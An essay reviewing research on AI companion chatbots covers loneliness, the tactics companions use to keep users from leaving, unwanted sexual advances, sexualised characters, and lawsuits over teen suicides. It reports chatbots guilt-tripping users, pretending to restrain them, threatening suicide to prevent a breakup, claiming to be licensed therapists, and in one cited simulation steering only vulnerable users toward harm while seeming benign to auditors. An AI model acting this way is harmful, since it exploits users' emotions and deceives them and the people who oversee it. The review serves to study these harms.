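*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people who discuss their relationships with chatbots. Members had often started using a chatbot for a practical purpose and become attached without intending to. One woman announced that her chatbot, Kasper, had proposed after five months of dating. She had sent it photos of rings she found online, and it chose one.

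These accounts complicate the idea that lonely people select themselves into using companions, because people who fall for a chatbot while using it for work can't all have been lonely and looking for a partner. Loneliness could still matter, since millions of people use ChatGPT for work without becoming attached to it, and those who do become attached may have been lonelier to begin with.

The benefits members reported most often were less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health. They also described emotional dependence and grief when an update changed their partner. The balance between benefits and harms in these posts isn't a good guide to users in general. Top-ranked posts are those the community liked, and the forum exists to support people in such relationships, so someone who left a chatbot in disgust has little reason to post there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also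 used a language model to classify the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. If each increases the other, a lonely person could become lonelier and use chatbots more over time.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested the relationship in both directions over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

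Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second finding depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but use did not predict a significant loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

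Their results can still be misleading about cause and effect if something else changes both chatbot use and isolation. The surveys included questions about events such as moving house and breaking up, which helps, but a decline can start without any of the listed events. Someone sliding into depression might turn to a chatbot within days and lose touch with friends over the following months, so that use comes first without causing the isolation. Surveys four months apart would also miss a spiral that takes a few weeks, and only 979 people answered all four.

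A better study would recruit people before they had tried a companion, question them every week or two, and combine their answers with usage records from the company. The Stanford team's later follow-up of Character.AI users did some of this, but it measured users' time with other people only at the end.

Reverse causation can't explain the results of the trials. The large French trial found that daily personal conversations made people lonelier, which agrees with the result from Folk and Dunn's single question. Most of the other trials that lasted several weeks found little or no effect on loneliness. By contrast, Character.AI users who came for companionship were worse off than other users, by about as much as single people were worse off than people in relationships. Much of that difference probably existed before they started using chatbots, although several years with a companion might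 have effects that a month-long trial can't detect.

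## Manipulation by companion apps

Researchers can't tell from time spent on a companion app whether users wanted to stay or found it hard to leave, so several teams have studied what the apps write when someone tries to leave.

### Warmth, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that they are going to bed. The reply "Sleep well, I enjoyed this" is warm. "You have an exam at nine, so get some rest" is persuasion, because it gives a reason the user can weigh. "You're leaving me alone again?" is manipulation if it works by making the user feel guilty.

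Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a similar distinction between persuasion and manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which covers politics, finance and health. In their account, rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly and succeeds only if these hold up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They consider manipulation harmful in itself, even when it fails, and ask separately whether the person ends up worse off.

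Real conversations often mix the two. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the example of someone who argues from true facts but selects only the convenient ones. Warmth is even harder to classify, because a companion that writes "I'll miss you" is claiming a feeling it may not have. If every such claim were manipulation, much of what companions write would be manipulation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, judges such behaviour by what the user asked for. It counts cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and even excitement at the user's return as engagement hooks when they are uncalled for, but has a separate instruction for users who requested a companion. Relying on the user's request is reasonable for a friendly greeting, but a request for a companion doesn't include a request to be made to feel that leaving is hard.

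Some definitions, including the one in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), also require manipulation to be intentional and covert. The covertness requirement fits companion apps poorly, because a guilt trip is often obvious. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) notes that defining manipulation as trickery leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Recognising a tactic may not protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users recognised manipulative design and still reported that it influenced them.

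Manipulation is hard to define by intent because a language model may have none in the ordinary sense, and its developers may never have wanted clingy replies. *Alignment of Language Agents* drops the intent requirement but excludes mere errors by counting only behavior that the model's training objective gives it an incentive to produce. Intent makes little difference to a user who stays up too late chatting, but it matters more for deciding whom to blame and what to fix, because a company can delete an instruction it wrote more easily than it can remove behavior the model learned in training.

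### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion, and with a companion from an earlier experiment. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest ones included one.

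For the main audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. After it exchanged four messages with a companion, the researchers sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, using a new account or conversation each time so that earlier chats couldn't affect the result. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by tactic and agreed almost every time.

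PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with at least one manipulative tactic, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish used none in its 200 replies. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

Of the 374 manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, and 20% pressed the user to answer a question. The companion appealed to fear of missing out in 16%, for example by mentioning a selfie it had just taken, and pretended to restrain the user in 13%, for example by grabbing their wrist. It ignored the goodbye in 3%. A few replies used more than one tactic.

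These rates describe how the apps respond to a new user after a few minutes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the rates also depend on which characters were popular, because the researchers picked from those on display. Most conversations contain no goodbye, so if users of the five apps say goodbye about as often as the people in the three earlier samples, roughly 4–9% of all conversations would include one of these replies.

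### How long people stayed, and why

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Participants were told to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a one-line goodbye and a fictional app's reply, then rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

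| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 (no significant difference) |
| Pretended restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 (no significant difference) |
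| Claimed need ("I exist solely for you") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

According to the study's abstract, manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure counts messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost none. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. The participants also said goodbye only because the program told them to, and people with their own reason to leave, such as needing sleep, might be harder to keep.

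Participants rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint of "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some wrote back only to tell the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the same hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

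Politeness seems to have mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. Even when Jessie pretended to grab their arm, 43.5% were polite, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

These results give little support to De Freitas's later theory that a companion's feigned distress keeps people chatting by making them feel responsible for it. Jessie's claim to need the user kept people chatting for less time than any of the other four tactics, and guilt explained none of the effect. But nobody can grow very attached to a chatbot in 15 minutes, and the theory predicts a stronger effect on people who are attached. A fair test would repeat the experiment with people who have had the same companion for months.

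The table also suggests that a company would be most tempted to use the curiosity hook, which kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit. Claims of need and pretended restraint didn't keep people as long and put many of them off. But the people who gave those ratings were imagining an app they had never used, and a devoted user might find possessiveness flattering.

### Relationships that were hard to leave

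For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten of them were still in the relationship, and 13 also shared parts of their chats.

Several companions asked their users for care. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and wouldn't accept her answer when she said yes. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

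Some companions also discouraged human contact. One was so jealous of a woman's real boyfriend that the woman began calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited him, the companion messaged her to ask why she was with someone else. In milder cases, one companion told a woman whose parents opposed a concert trip that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised always to support her. Another encouraged its user to go out and talk to people, but added that she always had it in the meantime. Chen and Hiniker count this as fostering co-dependency, though a good friend might say much the same.

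The most disturbing case involved a 21-year-old woman whose companion on Character.AI was another user's version of a mentally ill character from a book. She didn't know the book, and at first the chatbot seemed like a gentleman. It gave her imaginary earrings and shoes and more or less proposed. Later it told her she looked like an idiot. It made an ordinary dinner scene sexual, apologised when she told it to stop, and then started again. When she mentioned putting on a dress for a party, it told her to change because the dress would attract attention. When she eventually tried to break up with it, it begged her to stay and threatened suicide. The relationship ended after three to six months. She knew the character wasn't real, but the threat frightened her, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

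Chen and Hiniker found some participants by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. It does show that companions sometimes resist the end of a relationship, which the audit couldn't test, as well as the end of a conversation.

### Designed, learned or imitated?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to keep people using them, but interviews with users can't establish what a company intended. The chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend may have just been staying in character, since models learn from novels how jealous lovers talk. Character.AI is still responsible for allowing that behavior.

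Training on engagement could produce the same behaviour. In the simplest reward model that Irvine and colleagues built at Chai, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. By that standard, answering a goodbye with "before you go" scores higher than a gracious farewell that ends the chat, if it draws one more message. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps found to be manipulative. Chai may have changed its methods between 2023 and the audit, but the result still counts against the idea that engagement training is the main cause.

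The mix of tactics is weak evidence that the manipulative goodbyes come from fiction rather than from companies tuning them to keep people talking. Tuned goodbyes should have relied mostly on fear of missing out, which worked best in the experiment. The audit found that tactic in only 58 replies, slightly more than the 50 in which the character pretended to physically restrain the user, which repelled people. A character seizing the user's wrist also looks more like romantic fiction than a retention strategy.

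The evidence that manipulation is deliberate is much stronger for the apps' features than for their characters' replies, because developers had to plan and build the features. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. On Replika, Linky and Paradot, users earn relationship levels that unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Replika also shows a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away, and Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. The characters' replies varied when the researchers said they would delete each app. Nomi's character begged them to stay, while HiWaifu's walked away, but the researchers sent each app only one such message.

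Different evidence would bear on each explanation:

- **Design:** the company's hidden instructions to its model and its internal documents would be the best evidence. Outsiders rarely see these, so *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) explores whether an auditor can detect a manipulative goal set by a chatbot's operator from the replies alone.
- **Engagement training:** researchers could run the same characters on a model before and after this training, and see whether the goodbyes become clingier.
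- **Imitation:** they could have a model with no engagement training play both a jealous lover and a sensible friend. If only the lover clings, the character is probably responsible.

These causes can also combine. A manipulative line might come from a novel in the training data, training for engagement might make the chatbot use it more often, and the company might choose not to remove it because it keeps users chatting.

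Companion apps can avoid these tactics, whatever the cause. Flourish used none in 200 replies, so its true rate in conversations like these is probably below 1.5%. De Freitas and colleagues credit its focus on well-being, but unlike the others, it was also a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, so a single app can't show which difference mattered. The other five apps also let the user leave without manipulation in 63% of cases. It is less clear whether a company that depends on advertising or subscriptions could always do so without losing money.

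### What counting messages can't show about harm

The audit can't show how the replies affect people, because no human user received them. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. PolyBuzz's users may therefore be no worse off than Chai's, even though PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative replies was four times as high.

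Audits that use scripted conversations from new accounts could also miss the worst behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* found that, in simulations, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor posing as an ordinary user would have seen only the appropriate advice. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which analysed real transcripts, found tentative signs that Replika gives more advice to strongly attached users. That may be harmless, but it suggests that testing a new account doesn't reliably show how a companion treats someone who has used it for a year.

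The extra time is a minor harm by itself. Someone who lost 82 seconds every night would lose about eight hours a year. Repeated appeals would be more serious if they made people feel responsible for a companion, or kept them in a relationship they wanted to end. To test this, a company could randomly give some existing users a version that always accepts a goodbye, leave the others with the current one, and compare the two groups' sleep, time with friends and success in quitting over six months. Chai has already used similar tests to measure retention.

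## Sexual role-play: user reports, character catalogues and the few trials

People worry about sexual role-play with chatbots for several reasons. A chatbot may make unwanted advances, or send sexual content to a child. Adults who enjoy the role-play may find it hard to stop, or begin to expect human partners to be as compliant as a chatbot. Some of the stories depict abuse, which could make abuse seem normal or even attractive.

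Each worry needs different evidence. Users' complaints are good evidence that unwanted advances happen. A test account registered to a 13-year-old can show that an app has failed to protect children. Neither shows whether a willing adult is worse off after a year. That would take a long trial or repeated surveys. To learn how violent stories affect users, researchers would also have to measure what treatment they come to accept from a real partner.

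### Advances that users didn't want

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched for complaints about Replika in Google's American app store. They began with 154,315 reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023, dropped the very short and very long ones, and kept the 35,105 that a program classified as negative. GPT-3.5 then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, and the researchers removed 240 false positives, leaving 800. They defined harassment as any unwanted sexual behaviour that left the user feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated. This definition doesn't require intent, so a chatbot's behaviour can meet it.

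In 22% of the 800 reviews, users complained that Replika persisted with its inappropriate behaviour, often after they had objected. In 13%, they reported that it sent sexual photos or asked them for pictures. Another 12% described the advances as a sales technique: the chatbot flirted or sent a blurred photo, and the app then offered a subscription. One reviewer said that in the seventh message the chatbot claimed to have "missed" them and sent blurred lingerie pictures. In 11% of the reviews, users reported that safety features failed. One had set Replika to be a brother to prevent flirting, but it still flirted. About 40% of the reviews were too vague to classify.

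Some reviewers were annoyed, but others reported panic attacks. Several were frightened because the chatbot claimed to be watching them through their camera. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot probably made this up, but some people concluded that a human employee was typing the messages.

The timing of the complaints suggests that the company's decisions contributed to them. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters became able to send selfies. They peaked at about 3% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male characters. They fell after it restricted sexual role-play in early 2023. The peak came just before the press covered the story, so publicity can't easily explain it. But Replika also changed its language models several times, and a weak model that doesn't retain a refusal for more than a few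 minutes could keep pressing users without anyone having designed it to.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used screenshots instead of reviews. (This Zhang works in Singapore and did not lead the Stanford survey of Character.AI users.) They collected six years of posts from the largest Replika forum on Reddit, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers labelled 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. The harmful behaviour fell into six categories:

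| Category | Share of harmful instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing a sexual advance after a refusal |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user's daughter has been bullied |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Telling the user that they are a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Offering to help a user drink too much |
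| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has been watching the user |

Sexual misconduct made up nearly half of the first category and 16.3% of all harmful instances. It included sexual conversations with underage users and advances that adults rejected. Zhang and colleagues also separate incidents that the chatbot started from those in which it joined in or encouraged something the user had begun. This distinction matters for sexual role-play because a line that one user asked for can be an intrusion in another conversation.

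The 16.3% for unwanted advances is a share of the incidents that the study classed as harmful, not of users. It comes to 4.7% of all the excerpts, which users had chosen because they were touching, funny or shocking. Some users had provoked the behaviour, since a popular game on the forum was to hand Replika a virtual gun or knife and see what it did. GPT-4o also seems to have labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the researchers did. They found harm in 22.7% of their random sample, compared with 29.3% for the whole collection, a gap too large to be chance.

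The app store reviews can't show how common the problem is among users either. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected, but Replika had more than ten million registered users, and hardly any of them wrote a review. Angry people are more likely to write one, which makes the problem look more common than it is. But the count also misses people who deleted the app without writing a review, and the filters removed complaints in long or mostly positive reviews.

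Researchers would need a random sample of users or conversations to estimate how often this happens. Replika's owner could easily draw one from people who had chosen the "friend" setting and count how many received a sexual message after telling the chatbot to stop. Both studies also end in 2023, so they are weak evidence about companions that run on today's much better models.

### What users look for on Character.AI

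Many people want romantic or sexual stories, and the characters they write show what kind of stories they want. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) gathered descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters between April and August 2025. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular characters and a random 1,000, along with 2,078 Reddit posts by users of the platform.

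| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| One side has power over the other | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Jealous or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Set in a school | 20% | 14% |
| Character from existing fiction, games or other fandoms | 39% | 57% |

The "intimate" label covers wives and boyfriends, but also secret crushes and characters whose flirty manner suggests that romance is likely, so the 63% doesn't measure sexual content. The descriptions also show only what each character's creator wanted, since the researchers didn't see any conversations.

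The typical plot resembles that of a romance novel. The character usually has power over the user, who might be the assistant of a celebrity chief executive or owe money to a mafia boss. Among popular characters whose gender was stated, 87% of the descriptions included a man, which doesn't fit the common image of a lonely man with an artificial girlfriend.

Kieserman and colleagues conclude that much of this use is closer to fan fiction, in which amateurs write new stories about existing characters, than to a search for a replacement partner. The popular characters offer a situation to play through rather than a long relationship. Other evidence partly supports this. Few Character.AI users in the Stanford survey came mainly for companionship. In a survey by the dating company Match Group, 12% of single people aged 18 to 24 had tried a companion app in the previous three months. Of those who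 had tried one, 43% wanted role-play or simulation and 38% wanted genuine connection, according to Match Group's *AI is everywhere romance is still off limits*.

But a story can turn into a relationship. Half of the people in the Stanford survey described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner", and one of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study mentioned having a Character.AI husband. A catalogue of characters doesn't show whether someone plays the mafia romance once or returns to the same character every night for a year.

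On Reddit, users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. Some found the platform's filter blocked even cuddling and kissing, and they shared ways around it. Others were irritated or upset when a chatbot turned an ordinary story sexual, particularly one about a family. The balance of complaints is weak evidence about users in general, because users who want more explicit stories have a reason to stay on the forum and ask for help.

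### Stories about abuse

In the violent descriptions, the character threatens or hurts the user more often than the other way round, though the language is seldom graphic. Sometimes the character begins by hating and mistreating the user, who has to overcome this and make him fall in love.

Kieserman and colleagues suspect that such plots come from popular romance, where heroines have long fallen for their captors. Millions of people enjoy these novels without wanting to be kidnapped, but it is dangerous to believe that a violent man in real life will change if his partner loves him enough. A chatbot might make that idea more convincing than a novel does, since it addresses the user personally and responds to whatever she tries, or less convincing, because she controls the story and can end it whenever she likes. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether chatbots amplify, normalise or merely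 reflect these themes, and they don't know whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot.

A useful study would recruit people about to start this kind of role-play, along with readers of similar novels, and ask both groups at intervals what they would tolerate from a partner. It would also need to follow their actual relationships, because people can hold sensible opinions about abuse and still put up with it.

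Whether users have chosen what happens in a role-play seems to matter a great deal. One Reddit user replayed situations on Character.AI that had previously set off mental health crises, and called this an important part of recovery because nobody could get hurt. Another posted a scene of sexual coercion written by a chatbot, with a warning for others distressed by such scenes. The young woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews whose companion threatened suicide had picked a character from a book she didn't know, so she didn't know what she was agreeing to.

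Fan fiction sites deal with this problem by labelling stories, and Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI do the same. Labels would probably have helped that young woman. They can't work as well as they do for fan fiction, though, because an author labels a finished story, while a chatbot makes one up as it goes along.

### Sexual content and minors

The most damaging evidence about children comes from an internal Meta document that Reuters reported on in August 2025. Its rules for Meta's chatbots, which are offered on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, allowed romantic or sensual conversation with children but prohibited describing sexual acts to a child in role-play. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversation erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

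When a chatbot misbehaves, its maker can usually blame an unpredictable model for breaking the rules, but this document shows that the written rules permitted such conversations with children. It doesn't show how many children had them.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts run by its journalists, including some registered to minors. Meta called the tests artificial and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days.

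Both sides could be right, since the tests show that a persistent child could get past the safeguards, while Meta's figure suggests that few replies were sexual. But if teenagers received 100 million replies in a month, 0.02% would still be 20,000, and these might be concentrated among a few children who had long sexual conversations. Common Sense Media's testers easily obtained sexual material from three companion apps, but they likewise didn't measure how often users received it.

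Only 21 of the 800 Replika reviews came from people who identified themselves as minors. These reviewers expressed disgust more often than fear. One, who was in elementary school, wanted the chatbot to learn about boundaries. The small number does not show that few minors had such conversations, because children who enjoyed them or worried about getting into trouble would have had little reason to mention their age in a public review.

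Some characters are also written as minors. Kieserman and colleagues found that 23% of the popular character descriptions on Character.AI stated an age, and 21% of those included a character aged 13 to 17. That is about 5% of the popular characters, which doesn't support their claim that an overwhelming majority of the platform's characters are explicitly underage. Teenagers, whom the platform still admitted at the time, may have wanted characters their own age. The researchers' more serious concern is that adults can also create such characters and give them sexual traits, which might make the sexual exploitation of children seem normal. Character.AI's keyword filter doesn't reliably stop people from creating objectionable characters. The researchers reported one described as a paedophile, and it was still on the platform several months later.

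### What happens to willing adults

Adults who enjoy sexual role-play are the hardest group to assess because they have nothing to complain about at first. Fortune's *How will AI robots change sex love online dating* (2023), an article by researchers in the field, mentions early findings that people get about as much gratification from sexting with a chatbot as with another person. If those findings hold up, a chatbot could give real pleasure to someone without a partner, but it could also compete with an existing partner.

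Some users do lose control of how much they use chatbots. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 Reddit posts about "addiction" to chatbots, mostly on Character.AI, and a few included screenshots showing 19 hours or more of use in a day. One user who averaged nearly seven hours a day said it made them lonelier. Another was grateful that Character.AI had drawn them away from more harmful addictions, though it hadn't ended them. The posts can't show whether sexual stories are more compulsive than others, because they cover all kinds of use and people who feel addicted are more likely to post about addiction.

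PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* describes an American study in which people who used romantic and sexual AI more often were more depressed and less satisfied with life. The study also counted AI-generated sexual images and social media accounts that simulate ideal partners, so conversations with chatbots may explain little of the result. Depressed people may also use these to cheer themselves up.

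There is even less evidence on how chatbots change what people expect from a partner. One Reddit user doubted that any human partner could be as perfect as a chatbot had been. An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that sex dolls and robots turn sex from something people share into something they consume. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research that linked virtual romance to both weaker and stronger intentions to marry, through different psychological routes. People may not act on those intentions.

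No long-term trial of sexual role-play with a chatbot appears to exist. The companion trials that lasted several weeks didn't assign anyone to it, and the studies of sexual use are surveys, reviews or collections of posts. So nobody can say with confidence how a year of sexual role-play affects an adult.

Such a trial could recruit people who already want to use a chatbot in this way. A company introducing an adult mode, such as the one OpenAI planned for ChatGPT, could admit a random half of the adults who signed up and ask the rest to wait six months. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness, relationships and how often they had sex with other people. Some people on the waiting list would use another app, which would make any effect look smaller, but the study would still be far better than anything available now.

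### A dating simulator for single men

The study that came closest to testing benefits involved flirting but no sexual role-play. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes how David Lafortune and colleagues in Montreal recruited 32 heterosexual Canadian men who had been single for at least a year and were unhappy about it. On a website that resembled a dating app, each man chose a profile picture and then chatted by text with Marie, a chatbot whose persona had hobbies, opinions and some assertiveness.

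The session had three 15-minute stages. The men first made small talk and then shared something personal about their values, feelings or past relationships. In the last stage, Marie showed that she wasn't interested, so that they could experience rejection somewhere safe. A psychotherapist sat in the room and talked with them between stages about the thoughts the conversation had prompted.

The men were less anxious, less lonely and less distressed about their sex lives afterwards, and most of the improvement lasted for three months. They felt more attractive and confident during the first two stages and less so after the rejection. Their hostility, rigid views about gender and tendency to blame women didn't change.

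The study had no control group, so it can't show that Marie caused the improvement. The men spent part of an afternoon with a sympathetic therapist, which might have helped by itself. People also tend to volunteer for such studies when they feel particularly bad, so many would have felt better three months later anyway. A stronger trial would assign some men to the therapist and Marie, some to the therapist alone and some to a waiting list, then count how many in each group went on a date.

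In *Could GPT help with dating anxiety?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier suggested letting anxious people go on as many practice dates with a chatbot as they liked, with the option to rewind. He considered this entirely good, but thought the social value of Replika was an open question. Marie was likewise meant to prepare men for other people, and it turned them down. A commercial companion that rejected its customers would soon lose them, so the results for Marie tell us little about an app whose characters are always willing.

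### The argument from adult autonomy

The main argument for allowing sexual role-play is that adults should be free to choose it, just as they are free to read erotic novels, including violent ones. Nobody demands a trial showing that such novels do people good. A chatbot story usually involves no other person who could be coerced or infected, or whose secrets could get out. It also gives people somewhere private to explore interests they would be ashamed to mention to a partner. Kieserman and colleagues take this benefit seriously, and warn that if mainstream platforms filter too strictly, users may move to less regulated ones.

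One objection starts from the same respect for choice. Namvarpour and colleagues borrow a feminist account in which consent must be voluntary, informed, specific and easy to withdraw. A Replika user who wrote "no" several times and received more advances had not consented in any of these ways, and neither had the person whose chatbot posed as a friend and then tried to sell blurred photos. The researchers recommend safewords that always work, limits that the user sets at the start and regular checks that the user is comfortable. Supporters of adult autonomy should welcome these measures, which make it easier for people to get the stories they want and avoid the ones they don't.

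Critics can also argue that using these chatbots changes what people want. Someone who chooses an hour of role-play in January may be spending five hours a night on it by June, and the company may have trained its model to cause that increase. This is a serious objection to how some companies make money, but it applies equally to computer games and gambling, which most countries restrict but don't ban. The objection is stronger if many users end up in that position, and a long trial would help establish how many do.

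Role-play can also affect people other than the user. One popular character on Character.AI is a flirtatious boss based on the Korean singer Jungkook, with the user as his assistant, and real people may object to strangers acting out romances with them. Users' human partners may mind too. In Match Group's survey, two in five single people aged 18 to 39 said they would refuse to date someone who used a companion app, although Match Group, as a dating company, has an interest in publicising that.

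Protecting children is the strongest reason for restricting an adult product, because any app that allows explicit stories has to keep them out. Age assurance would exclude many children, but adults may have to show their face or an identity document to a company that also stores their sexual fantasies.

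## Deaths, self-harm and lost companions: case reports and court claims

Several families say a chatbot contributed to a child's death. Their lawsuits have probably shaped the public debate more than any experiment or survey, partly because the complaints quote the conversations at length. Most of the claims are still allegations, and many concern ChatGPT, a general assistant, rather than a companion app.

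### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Garcia's complaint. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters based on the television series Game of Thrones, and some of these conversations were romantic and sexual. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In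 *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that one chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When her son confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help.

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She also let Garcia sue over the app as a defective product, but only for design flaws, such as the lack of an age check, not for ideas its characters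 expressed.

The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she was wrong on both points. He says that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what its characters say. His objection is strong where the complaint concerns a character's remarks about suicide, but weaker for a missing age check, which a company could add without changing any conversation. Goldman also argued that the government can't require online age checks, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them for pornographic sites.

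Goldman expected the case to look different once the defendants could present evidence, but they settled first. The January 2026 agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other families' cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court papers did not include the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). Companies settle both strong and weak claims, so the agreement is weak evidence of who was right.

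The public may never see the full record. Garcia testified that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but she had not been allowed to read them, because the company called them trade secrets.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Fortune (2025) reports that he started using ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about his mental health. His parents allege that it discussed suicide methods with him and offered crisis resources only some of the time. They also allege, in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that it presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam", which would mean that a general assistant had become his companion.

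According to the complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are accurate, the conversations continued even though OpenAI's own system had repeatedly detected self-harm content.

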